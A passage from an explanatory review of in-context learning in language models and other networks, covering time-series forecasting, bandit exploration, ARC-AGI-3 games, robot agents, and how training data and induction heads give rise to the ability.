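A good forecast must also get the uncertainty right, and the uncertainty varies from step to step. The slope of the curve is 2.34 at 0.2 and zero at 0.5, so noise of 0.01 moves the next value by about 0.023 at 0.2 and hardly at all at 0.5. LLaMA-2's predictions followed both the curve and this change in uncertainty. The model could not have memorised the series, because a thousand three-digit values can form about 10³⁰⁰⁰ different sequences and its training text had only about 10¹² tokens.

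For most of the systems, the error fell roughly as a power of the context length. On the noisy logistic map with a long context, LLaMA-2 beat a small neural network that Liu and colleagues had trained on the same history. But extra context helped little when a series jumped at random among a fixed set of about nine or more states. For Brownian motion, a random drift that never settles into a fixed range, the error stopped falling after roughly 100 steps.

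### Copying an earlier stretch

A falling error curve doesn't show that a model has inferred the rule, because a much simpler method produces the same kind of curve. The method, described in *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025), finds the earlier stretch of the series that most closely matches the last few values and copies what followed it.

In the shop series, the last three values are 80, 110, 95. The closest earlier match is 70, 100, 85, so the method copies the four numbers that followed it, 55, 80, 110 and 95. The forecasts follow the seasonal pattern, but each is 10 too low because the method ignores the trend.

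Zhang and Gilpin tested copying on 135 chaotic systems, which have no such trend and keep returning close to earlier states. They compared it with six pretrained forecasting models, including TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. With 512 past values, copying was more accurate than all six and took about a millionth of the computation of Chronos. On four further problems, it was always among the top three, though not always the best. Several of the pretrained models tended to flatten their forecasts towards the average.

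The power law follows from geometry. A longer history is more likely to contain a close match. If the system's states fill a d-dimensional shape, the distance to the nearest earlier state shrinks roughly as

L^(−1/d)

where L is the length of the history. In two dimensions, four times as much history halves the distance, and the error of the next forecast halves with it. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this could partly explain Liu and colleagues' results, since induction heads that learned to copy text could also copy numbers.

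Their theory doesn't cover strongly random series, such as jumps between states. But a simple tally of which state followed which is enough for those series, and LLaMA-2's error curve resembled the tally's. So Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the model used its context, but they don't establish that it found anything like the formula 3.9x(1 − x).

Copying isn't the whole story either. Chronos beat it when the history was short, perhaps by continuing the local trend.

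### Examples from related series

A shop that opened six months ago doesn't have a full year of sales to forecast from, but other shops' sales may show what happens in the fourth quarter. Das and colleagues adapted TimesFM to use such examples. Their version takes up to 50 excerpts from related series before the history it has to continue, with a separator token after each excerpt. Without the separators, one shop's rising sales followed by another's falling sales could look like a single series that rises and then falls.

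This restores something like a few-shot prompt, except that each example is a whole series instead of an input-output pair. Das and colleagues had to train the model to use these examples, so they continued its pretraining on groups of 50 stretches from the same series or dataset. They built the inner loop deliberately, as Santoro and colleagues had done with characters.

On the 18 datasets, the examples version had 7% less error than the original TimesFM. A version with a longer history improved by only 1%, while four examples of the same total length improved it by 3%, so the benefit didn't come just from having more numbers. In a later test on 23 datasets, *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) found that the examples worked as well as fine-tuning the original model on each dataset. Some of the examples came from the target's own past, so not all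 of the gain came from other series.

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, measured how much related series improve a model's forecasts. The model's attention layers let related series exchange information, and the researchers can switch this exchange off. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, switching it on raised the model's skill, its average improvement over repeating the last season, by 4.1 percentage points. The model and the targets are the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the additional context. Chronos-2 could use relations between real series even though it had learned about such relations entirely from artificial data.

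Google's TimesFM-3 also takes several series at once, along with facts known in advance, such as the dates of a promotion. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that the model ranked first among pretrained forecasters on three benchmarks in August 2026. They didn't compare it with general language models.

*Chronicle* (2026) describes a single model trained on both text and number series. It still did worse than the specialist models on one of the same benchmarks, probably in part because only about 8% of its training computation went to series.

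### Values outside the history

Copying and rule-finding give the same answer when the future repeats the past, so a test that separates them has to include conditions that the history doesn't contain. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has 37,665 tasks on simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the history shows how a series responded when some outside factors changed.

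Suppose traffic falls when a road toll rises, and the history includes tolls of £2 and £4. In a "replay" task, the model predicts traffic when the toll is £4 again, and in a "novel" task it predicts traffic at £8. The toll is an input, so this is no longer a bare number series, but the model still has to work out the toll's effect from the history.

The table gives skill, here the percentage reduction in error compared with simply repeating the last value. The figures for TimesFM-3 are approximate.

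| Model | Kind | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General language model | 84.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General language model | 84.3 | 42.6 |
| TS-ICL | Pretrained forecaster | 80.4 | 23.6 |
| TimesFM-3 | Pretrained forecaster | 75 | 42 |
| XGBoost | Decision trees fitted to the history | 65.0 | 6.7 |
| Linear regression | Straight-line rule fitted to the history | 49.0 | −6.7 |

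XGBoost's score on novel tasks is a rough guide to what a forecaster can achieve without extrapolating, because decision trees can hardly predict beyond the outcomes they have seen. Both language models did far better. The effect of extra history also suggests that they were doing more than copying, since a model can copy from one past event but needs several to see how an effect changes with the size of its cause. As the number of past events grew from one to 64, Claude's skill on novel tasks rose from 24% to 58%, while replay scores stayed roughly flat for most models.

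The drop from replay to novel tasks is still large. Some of it may be unavoidable. An effect can level off or change slope beyond the observed range, so even an ideal learner could not be sure of the answer from the history.

Over all tasks, Claude scored 72.5% and Gemini 70.0%, ahead of the best pretrained forecaster, t0-gamma, at 64.5%. Unlike GPT-3 in LLMTime, these language models reasoned before answering. This mattered for Gemini, which scored only 58.2% at a lower reasoning setting. The language models took about five minutes per series, while t0-gamma needs less than a twentieth of a second. Their lead disappeared on the hardest novel tasks. With one outside factor, both had a skill of 75%, but with five changing together Claude fell to 19% and Gemini to 15%, below t0-gamma's 27%.

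## Can a model gather its own evidence by acting?

When a model acts, its choices partly determine what its context will contain, whereas a forecaster receives the same history whatever it predicts. Each action can earn a reward and provide information, but the action with the highest immediate reward may provide little information. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. A model does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a task within one context by learning from the results of its own actions, with its weights unchanged.

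### The machine nobody goes back to

Suppose machine A pays out with probability 0.6 and machine B with probability 0.5. A player who doesn't know this tries each machine once. A fails and B pays with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, a greedy player, who always pulls the machine with the better average so far, will never return to A. A's average stays at zero unless the player pulls it again, and B's average stays above zero after one success. Over the remaining 98 of 100 pulls, the player can expect 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 fewer rewards than from pulling A.

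If A had really been worse by 0.1, ten more pulls would have lost only one reward on average. They might not have settled the matter, though, since a machine that gives a reward 60% of the time has a 37% chance of giving five or fewer in ten pulls. A good player therefore has to stay open to changing its mind for quite a while.

One standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each machine a score equal to its average plus a bonus for uncertainty:

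average + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that machine. After the unlucky start, this player pulls B twice more. If B has now paid on two of its three pulls, its score is 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63. A's score is 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the player goes back to A on the fifth pull.

In Thompson sampling, another method, the player draws a plausible payout probability for each machine from their current beliefs and pulls the machine with the higher draw. If all probabilities were equally likely at the start, then after one failure for A and one success for B, A's draw is higher one time in six, so the player may return to A on the next pull.

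The inequality in the wide definition doesn't capture this trade-off, because it compares losses at a single step. For any single pull, the greedy choice is best given what the player believes. Exploration only improves later pulls, so it has no value on the last one. To learn to explore, a system needs training that accounts for the rest of the sequence.

### Training a network by letting it act

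Wang and colleagues trained their slot-machine player this way, counting rewards over all 100 pulls. Duan and colleagues trained a similar network in the same year and let it play several episodes of one task without clearing its memory. They adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes, so looking around a maze in the first episode could raise the total if it shortened the second. After training they fixed the weights, and the network used what it had found in a new maze to reach the goal faster on its next attempt.

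In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020), an agent explores a simulated room to collect words instead of rewards. The room contains three household objects, and when the agent looks at one, it receives a nonsense name, such as "This is a dax". The program then rearranges the room and tells the agent to pick up the dax. The names change in every episode, as the labels did in Santoro and colleagues' character task.

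Training adjusted the agent's weights to increase its reward for lifting the right object and to improve its reconstruction of the images and words it had received. After a billion steps, the best agents succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random. Without the reconstruction task, a transformer with the same memory stayed at 32%. The episodes rewarded in-context learning equally in both cases, so this is another example of suitable data not being enough.

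Hill and colleagues then fixed the weights and changed the episodes. An agent trained with three objects per room succeeded about 70% of the time with five and 50% with eight. Agents trained on 20 different objects did almost as well with new ones. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this resembles a few-shot prompt only in its broad structure. The agent first learns which word goes with an object and later has to find the object when given the word, and in between it deals with raw images and movements.

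During training, however, the agent received a small reward, a tenth of the main one, for visiting each object. Without it the task was too hard to learn, because the benefit of looking at an object came only much later. A bonus for surprising observations also solved this problem, but it too rewards exploration directly. Wang and colleagues' player received only the rewards from the machines, with no extra reward for exploring.

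In 2023, Bauer and colleagues trained an agent on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Some tasks had hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. The agent had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. On unfamiliar tasks, with its weights fixed, it tested possible rules and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did.

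### Learning from a record of someone else's learning

Training a network by letting it act is slow, but a model can also learn from recordings of other systems. Laskin and colleagues did this with a method they called algorithm distillation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved everything it did. One task was to find an invisible goal in a dark room. In a record of this task, the algorithm wanders aimlessly at first and later heads straight for the goal. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of the record covering several attempts.

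To predict well, the transformer has to capture how the behaviour improves. With its weights fixed, it first explored a new task, then improved over successive attempts. Training on a finished expert's actions alone did not produce this improvement, because an expert's record contains no learning to imitate. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes training on such records as laborious, expensive and possibly specific to the tasks chosen.

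Training on records of experts' actions causes a subtler problem, which Ortega and colleagues have analysed. An expert's actions often reflect what the expert knows, so a model can learn to infer facts from them. It may then make the same inference from its own actions, even though these give it no new information about those facts.

Suppose one of two machines pays 60% of the time and the other 40%. An expert knows which is which and pulls the better one nine times out of ten. A model trained on the expert's records correctly learns that every pull of A multiplies the odds that A is better by nine. Then the model plays for itself, with no idea which machine is better, and happens to start with A. In the notation of causal theory,

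P(A is better | the expert pulled A) = 0.9

P(A is better | do(pull A)) = 0.5

where "do" marks an action that someone chose without regard to the hidden fact. If the model uses the first formula for its own pull, it becomes more confident for no reason. It is then more likely to pull A again, which increases its confidence further.

Losing doesn't correct the mistake. A failure should multiply the odds that A is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, but the mistaken factor of nine makes the multiplier 9 × 2/3 = 6. After ten straight losses on A, the model puts the odds that A is the better machine at 6¹⁰, or about 60 million to one, when they should be about 58 to one against.

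The difficulty arises when the person or system in the record knew something that the record doesn't contain. Networks trained through their own actions avoid it because they chose those actions without any hidden information. Algorithm distillation mostly avoids it too, since the recorded algorithm also started without information about the task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention a third approach, by Lee and colleagues, who trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of play. If such a model estimates from one failure and one success that A has a one-in-six chance of being the better machine, it can carry out Thompson sampling by pulling A with that probability.

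Language models learn mainly from text, and the people who write it often know more than they write down. Someone who writes "the fault is in the pump" has usually looked at the pump. A model might write the same sentence as a guess and then continue as though someone had checked. Lampinen and colleagues therefore acknowledge that a model trained only on recorded data may have trouble using its in-context learning when it has to act.

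Lampinen and other colleagues had given a partial answer in 2023. They trained networks to imitate an expert who did not know the causal links between a set of variables. The expert first experimented, changing variables to see what happened, and then used the results to pursue a goal. Although the networks never acted during training, they could afterwards run such experiments themselves and use causal links that had not appeared in the training data. Language models could also generalise strategies for experimenting from a few examples that included explanations and reasoning.

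This shows that passive training can produce active strategies if someone in the data is really experimenting. It doesn't refute Ortega and colleagues' argument, because the expert in these records started out as ignorant as the network would be. Ordinary text contains plenty of such experimentation, for example in laboratory notes and in online threads where people try one repair after another. But it also contains much writing by people who already know the answer, and we can't tell from the argument alone which kind of text has more influence.

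### Language models at the slot machines

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main problem, one of five machines gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. At every step the model received a description of the game and the results so far, then chose a machine. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by adding a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, replacing the list of past pulls with an average for each machine, or asking the model to reason before answering.

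The table gives results for 100 pulls. Each language model row covers ten runs, so 50% means five runs. "Lost the best machine" means the player never pulled it in the second half. In the last column, 1 would mean the player used all five machines equally.

| Player | Lost the best machine | Pulled a machine with the best average | Use of the least-used machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
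| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best machine about as often as the greedy player did. In a longer test of 500 pulls, this happened in more than 60% of runs. When GPT-4 instead answered with a probability for each machine, it kept spreading its pulls without settling on the best one. Only one combination of model and prompt succeeded in all the experiments, and the same prompt failed in three of ten runs when the reminder to reason was removed from the end of the message.

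Supplying averages also helped. Over 200 pulls and 40 runs, GPT-4 lost the best machine in 3% of runs when the prompt included the averages and in 12% when it had to work from the raw list. Both prompts contained enough information to find the best machine, so GPT-4 apparently had trouble summarising its own experience.

The successful prompt did not clearly earn more than the greedy player. Its median score over 200 pulls was 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the greedy player, on a scale where 0 means always pulling a bad machine and 1 means always pulling the best. But a greedy player that fails in just under half its runs can still have a good median, because the median doesn't reflect how bad those failures are. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore relied more on whether a player had stopped pulling the best machine, which predicts how it will do in a longer game.

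The paper also warns against simply calling GPT-4 greedy. On an easier problem, with a larger difference between the machines, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy player and usually did well. On the harder problem, with the basic prompt, it chose a machine with the best average only about half the time.

Later work found that a model can work out what to do and still not do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 27B correctly worked through the UCB method in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time, and the option UCB recommended only 21% of the time. Reinforcement learning on its own reasoning made a smaller Gemma 2 model explore more and reduced, but didn't eliminate, its tendency to repeat whichever action had appeared most often in the context.

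That tendency resembles the causal mistake, in which a model treats its own past choices as evidence of what it should choose. But the model could also just be copying frequent tokens, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Models can also misuse what they have learned about rewards. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that models partly judge a reward by comparing it with the alternative available at the time. In a made-up example, a model chooses between rewards of 5 and 4, and separately between rewards of 10 and 8. If later offered the 5 and the 8, it may prefer the 5 because that was the better option in its original pair, while the 8 was the worse option in its own. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that a model's prior associations with words also bias its exploration.

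### Games without instructions

Unlike slot-machine tasks, which come with an explanation, the simple video games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, have no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click. A language model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, the model has to use the results of its actions to work out what the objects do, how the game changes and what might count as winning. Later levels add new rules to those the player has already discovered.

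The benchmark measures how quickly a player learns as well as whether it wins. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a limit slightly above the human score. Taking twice as many actions therefore earns 25%, and later levels count for more. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. For games with five levels, a model could get that score by finishing just the first level at human speed in one game out of 13. (The foundation states that humans can solve all the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that any one person could complete them all.)

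Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 99.9% on a set of unpublished games. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%.

The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in two setups. The standard one carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed it when a conversation grew long.

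| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model had the same weights in both columns, so the difference must come from what it could still use from earlier in the game. When it had only its notes, more reasoning effort raised the score a good deal, perhaps because the model needed it to work things out again or write better notes. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, more effort made almost no difference.

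ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra kept track of what it had learned by turning the games into logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking their state and planning moves. GPT-4 had needed someone else to reduce a list of wins and losses to five averages, but GPT-6 Astra could summarise much more complicated experience for itself.

It is less clear how much of the early difficulty lay in exploration. *DiG-bench* (2026) tests models on text games with hidden rules, both with and without the rules supplied, which helps separate discovering a rule from applying it. The researchers also wrote text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, and humans did not show the same advantage in the number of steps on these. Some of the original difficulty may therefore have come from visual perception and spatial reasoning, although the text versions were not exact copies.

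The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that perception was the obstacle. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers added a harness, software that manages the model's inputs, tools and memory. The model could evidently handle the images given the right strategy. But in another game, it scored 0% with or without the same harness. The foundation concludes that a hand-built harness can supply a strategy that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

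Harnesses have improved greatly since then. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open language model for a competition that allowed no internet access and only limited hardware. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. The files remain after a context ends, and the model can read them into a later one. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or add a separately learned exploration strategy.

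A developer could still train a model on many similar games before the test. The foundation wants to exclude such training from its official scores as far as possible, because it aims to measure general intelligence. The training matters less for the question of in-context learning. It can store a method of exploration in the weights, as it did for Wang and colleagues' player, but the model still has to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from the context.

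High scores on these games also don't establish that a model explores well when results are noisy. One key press in a rule-governed game may reveal what the key does, while one pull of a slot machine reveals very little, so the player has to judge whether a poor early result was just bad luck. GPT-4 did much better at the slot machines when the difference between them was large.

### Robots that try and robots that look

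A robot faces both kinds of uncertainty, and its mistakes can break things. In *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between adapting to the results of actions and learning from teaching. The robot's weights stay fixed in both cases. If a part meets resistance during assembly, the robot can discover that the fit is tighter than usual. It is unlikely to discover the required order of assembly this way, so someone has to demonstrate or explain the order.

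Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, combine the two. GPT-6 Astra directs a simulated robot and calls a separate model to grasp objects, and neither model's weights change. The system already kept written notes from earlier attempts. Bao and colleagues point out that such notes can record that a grasp failed but can't easily describe a good one, so they added a video of someone performing the task in a different layout, divided into stages and short clips. The agent studies an outline before it starts and chooses which clips to watch as it works, for instance just before closing the gripper or after dropping something.

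On a benchmark that changes the instructions or moves the objects, success rose from 92.6% to 96.5%. The 92.6% figure came from another group's runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Bao and colleagues ran both versions themselves on 120 variants from a second benchmark, where successes rose from 104 to 115. Choosing when to look seems to have been important, since the system gained up to 12 percentage points on the longest tasks, while putting still images or the whole video into the context added at most two points.

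Watching a clip doesn't move the robot or risk breaking anything, but it takes time and uses up context. In some failed episodes, the agent kept rewatching a step that no clip could help it fix, so Bao and colleagues included an option to limit how often it can watch each clip.

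## Where do these abilities come from in training?

Base models can follow simple instructions, continue number series and take on roles, even though they are trained only to predict text. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models learn these abilities from ordinary language, in which words depend on earlier words at every distance, from the same clause to several pages back. Many of the names and facts in a document are also too rare to memorise, so the model has to get them from the context.

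### What ordinary sentences require

The simplest dependencies are grammatical. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb has to be "feed", not "feeds", to agree with "boys" four words earlier, even though a singular noun and a singular verb come in between. Elman's 1991 network, one of the first neural language models, predicted the right verb form in new sentences of this kind. The skill works with any subject, but it only chooses between two verb forms. Using the topic to choose a sense of "bank" is similarly limited to a few options.

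Resolving pronouns is more demanding. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it refers to the suitcase. The context provides two candidates and a relation between them, roughly "A doesn't fit in B, so A is the bigger one". This inference works for any two objects, including pairs the model has never seen together, though it also requires some knowledge of containers. Early transformers made good progress on such sentences, but usually after fine-tuning, and some of their success may have come from simple word associations.

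Of the dependencies in ordinary text, parallel sentences are the most like a few-shot prompt. After "Alex has a pet snake", a reader expects "Blake has a pet" to continue with an animal. The first sentence works like a demonstration and the second like a query, and the same skill applies to any template a writer repeats. Writers repeat templates for clarity and because people tend to reuse a construction they have just heard. Topic is the loosest dependency. An article about human figures in prehistoric art makes words about caves and pigments more likely for pages. Knowing the topic helps predict almost any document, but only by shifting many probabilities a little.

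These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that a model needs such sentences to become a few-shot learner. Testing that requires changing the training data and measuring the effect on few-shot learning.

### Clusters and rare items

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues started from two facts about natural text. Most words are rare. Words also come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once in a document will probably appear again soon. They built both properties into sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character's class appeared three times among the eight. One other class also appeared three times, so the network couldn't just give the most common label.

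Each class kept its label throughout training, unlike in Santoro and colleagues' task, so the network could also memorise the labels and ignore the context. To find out which it had done, Chan and colleagues tested it on two classes it had never seen, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so that it had to use the context to find the right label. They also tested it on familiar classes but left the ninth character's class out of the context, so that it had to rely on labels stored in its weights.

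The network learned better from context and stored less in its weights as the share of bursty sequences grew. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters, had the same effect. So did giving each class several possible labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. Using many people's drawings of a character instead of a single image also helped, which surprised the researchers. The variation made both kinds of learning harder, but it hindered memorising more.

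A language model needs both abilities, and networks trained on equally common classes didn't keep both. Chan and colleagues found a way out by making some classes much more common than others, with the class of rank x appearing in proportion to

1/x^α

When α was 0, all classes were equally common and the network learned only from context. With a large α, it learned the common labels and lost its in-context learning. At α = 1, it did well on both tests. By this formula, the ten most common of the 12,800 classes then make up about 29% of the data, enough for the network to memorise them, while thousands of others rarely appear. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

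The design of the network also mattered. Recurrent networks with the same number of layers and parameters never beat chance on the in-context test. Recurrent networks can learn in context, as Wang and colleagues' slot-machine player did, but that player had no other way to earn rewards, whereas these networks had an alternative to in-context learning. Transformers seem to develop the ability even when they have such an alternative.

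### Removing parallel phrases from real text

Handwritten characters differ greatly from the web pages used to train language models. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched real text for pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013".

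To find such pairs automatically, they gave a small GPT-2 model one step of training on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the end of the later phrase better. If w is the original set of weights and w′ the set after that step, the strength of the pair is

log p(x | c, w′) − log p(x | c, w)

where x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text just before it. Strong pairs included repetitions, shared grammar, and facts such as a basketball player's name followed by a position. The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average.

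The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each strong pair with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text. They damaged the same number of tokens in every condition. They tested the models on nine few-shot tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives the average fall in accuracy above chance, relative to training on clean text.

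| Tokens replaced | Relative fall in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text in other ways | 17.5% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, except repetitions | 37.9% |
| Ends of parallel phrases | 51.1% |

The models in the third row still saw every exact repetition in the text, yet their few-shot accuracy at copying fell by 81.8%. Practice on one kind of pattern evidently helped with another. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models trained without parallel phrases scored within half a point of those trained with random damage, so they hadn't become worse at the tasks in general.

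The 51% figure probably overstates how much a model needs parallel phrases, though. Chen and colleagues started with models that could already learn in context, and they placed the random tokens exactly where an earlier phrase would have helped. They did this to train the models to stop relying on earlier phrases, since merely skipping those tokens would have left the old ability in place. A model trained from scratch on text without parallel phrases might develop the ability another way. The researchers trained no models from scratch, and the largest model they used had only 1.6 billion parameters.

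### Induction heads

Repeated text also trains a mechanism called the induction head. When a sequence contains A B and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. For example, if the name "Dursley" has already appeared in a passage of *Harry Potter*, the head makes "ley" more likely after the next "Durs". This mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers.

1. The first head works at every token and copies information from the token before it. The list of numbers for "leys" now also records that "Durs" came just before.
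2. Later in the text, "Durs" appears again and the model has to predict the next token.
3. The second head, which is the induction head proper, compares the current token with those records. The best match is the earlier "leys", because its record contains "Durs".
4. The head copies "leys" forward and raises its probability.

The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a looser version, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, could account for most in-context learning in large models.

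Their evidence begins with timing. The sudden jump in their in-context learning score came after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. Models with one layer, which can't combine two heads in this way, had neither. The researchers then changed the network so that each token's key (the part that other tokens match against) could mix in the key of the token before it:

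k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This does the first head's job in advance. One-layer models now learned in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in twelve models with up to seven billion parameters. It measured both few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues' score, which tracks the loss on ordinary text. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some of the heads that carry function vectors don't behave like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two groups barely overlapped,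 but heads that scored high as one type tended to score fairly high as the other, so removing the top induction heads also removed some heads that carried function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference narrowed as models grew. These two common measures of "in-context learning" therefore depend on different parts of the network, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

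Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning as an early stage. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of these had started as strong induction heads, while no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complicated function-vector mechanism. They haven't tested this by suppressing induction heads during training, and some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

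### Strategies that appear and fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that their networks sometimes learned from context at first and later came to rely more on information stored in their weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer transformer to find out why. The experiments again used characters with fixed labels, but with only two labelled images before the query, one of them from the query's class.

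Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and Y always has 25. The researchers swapped the two labels in a test prompt and asked about X. A network that follows the context answers 25, and one that follows its training answers 24. Early in training, the network mostly followed the context. By the end it followed its training, but it needed the correct label to be somewhere in the prompt, attached to either image, and scored barely above chance without it. The network therefore ended up using both, taking a short list of labels from the context and using its weights to choose among them.

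Both strategies use the network's second layer, which finds a label and copies it. This layer hardly changed once formed. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as before. The change was in the first layer. Its heads at first attended from each token to the previous one, as in an induction head, but later attended from each token to itself, so the labels no longer carried information about the images beside them.

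Sharing also helped in-context learning to start. A new network trained on sequences with reshuffled labels, where only the context could help, made little progress for a long time. With its second layer and output weights fixed to those from the hybrid network, it learned quickly. In-context learning thus emerged more easily when it wasn't the only strategy that worked, but it never appeared if the hybrid strategy had fully formed first.

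Singh and colleagues condensed this into a small model of training, which in outline is

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + αC

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of the hybrid. The loss includes their product, so reducing either error lowers the loss. The number μ puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, since only a perfect hybrid brings the product to zero. C grows when the network keeps both strategies at once, and α sets the size of that penalty. Each strategy relies on three components, two of which are shared. The hybrid's own component is larger, so the network learns it more slowly. In simulations, in-context learning appeared first, helped to build the shared components and then disappeared.

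If the handicap μ is zero, the network should keep whichever strategy it learns faster. In the characters task, the handicap came from differences in handwriting, because the network had to match two people's drawings of the same character, while the label was always identical. When the researchers used the same drawing in the context and the query, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer transformer. Words in text recur exactly, which may be one reason language models keep the ability.

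Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found four competing strategies in an even simpler task. Their sequences came from Markov chains, in which the next of ten states depends only on the current one. One pair of strategies weighs up the chains from training according to how well each explains the sequence. The other pair works out the probabilities from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one strategy counts single states and the other counts transitions. The best strategy for an unfamiliar chain estimates the probability that state j follows state i as

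(1 + times j has followed i) / (k + times i has occurred before)

where k is the number of states. With two states this has the same form as the rule for the coin of unknown bias.

Which strategy dominated depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the context. With few training chains, the transformer did badly on new ones, but it improved abruptly once there were more than about 64. With 128 chains, its predictions for new chains became much better after roughly 600 steps and then got worse again as training continued, while its predictions for familiar chains did not. A weighted mixture of the four strategies reproduced the model's probabilities almost exactly. Park and colleagues therefore doubt that general claims about in-context learning will hold in every setting. (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the choice between strategies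 as rational, which is a matter for theory.)

### Real pretraining runs

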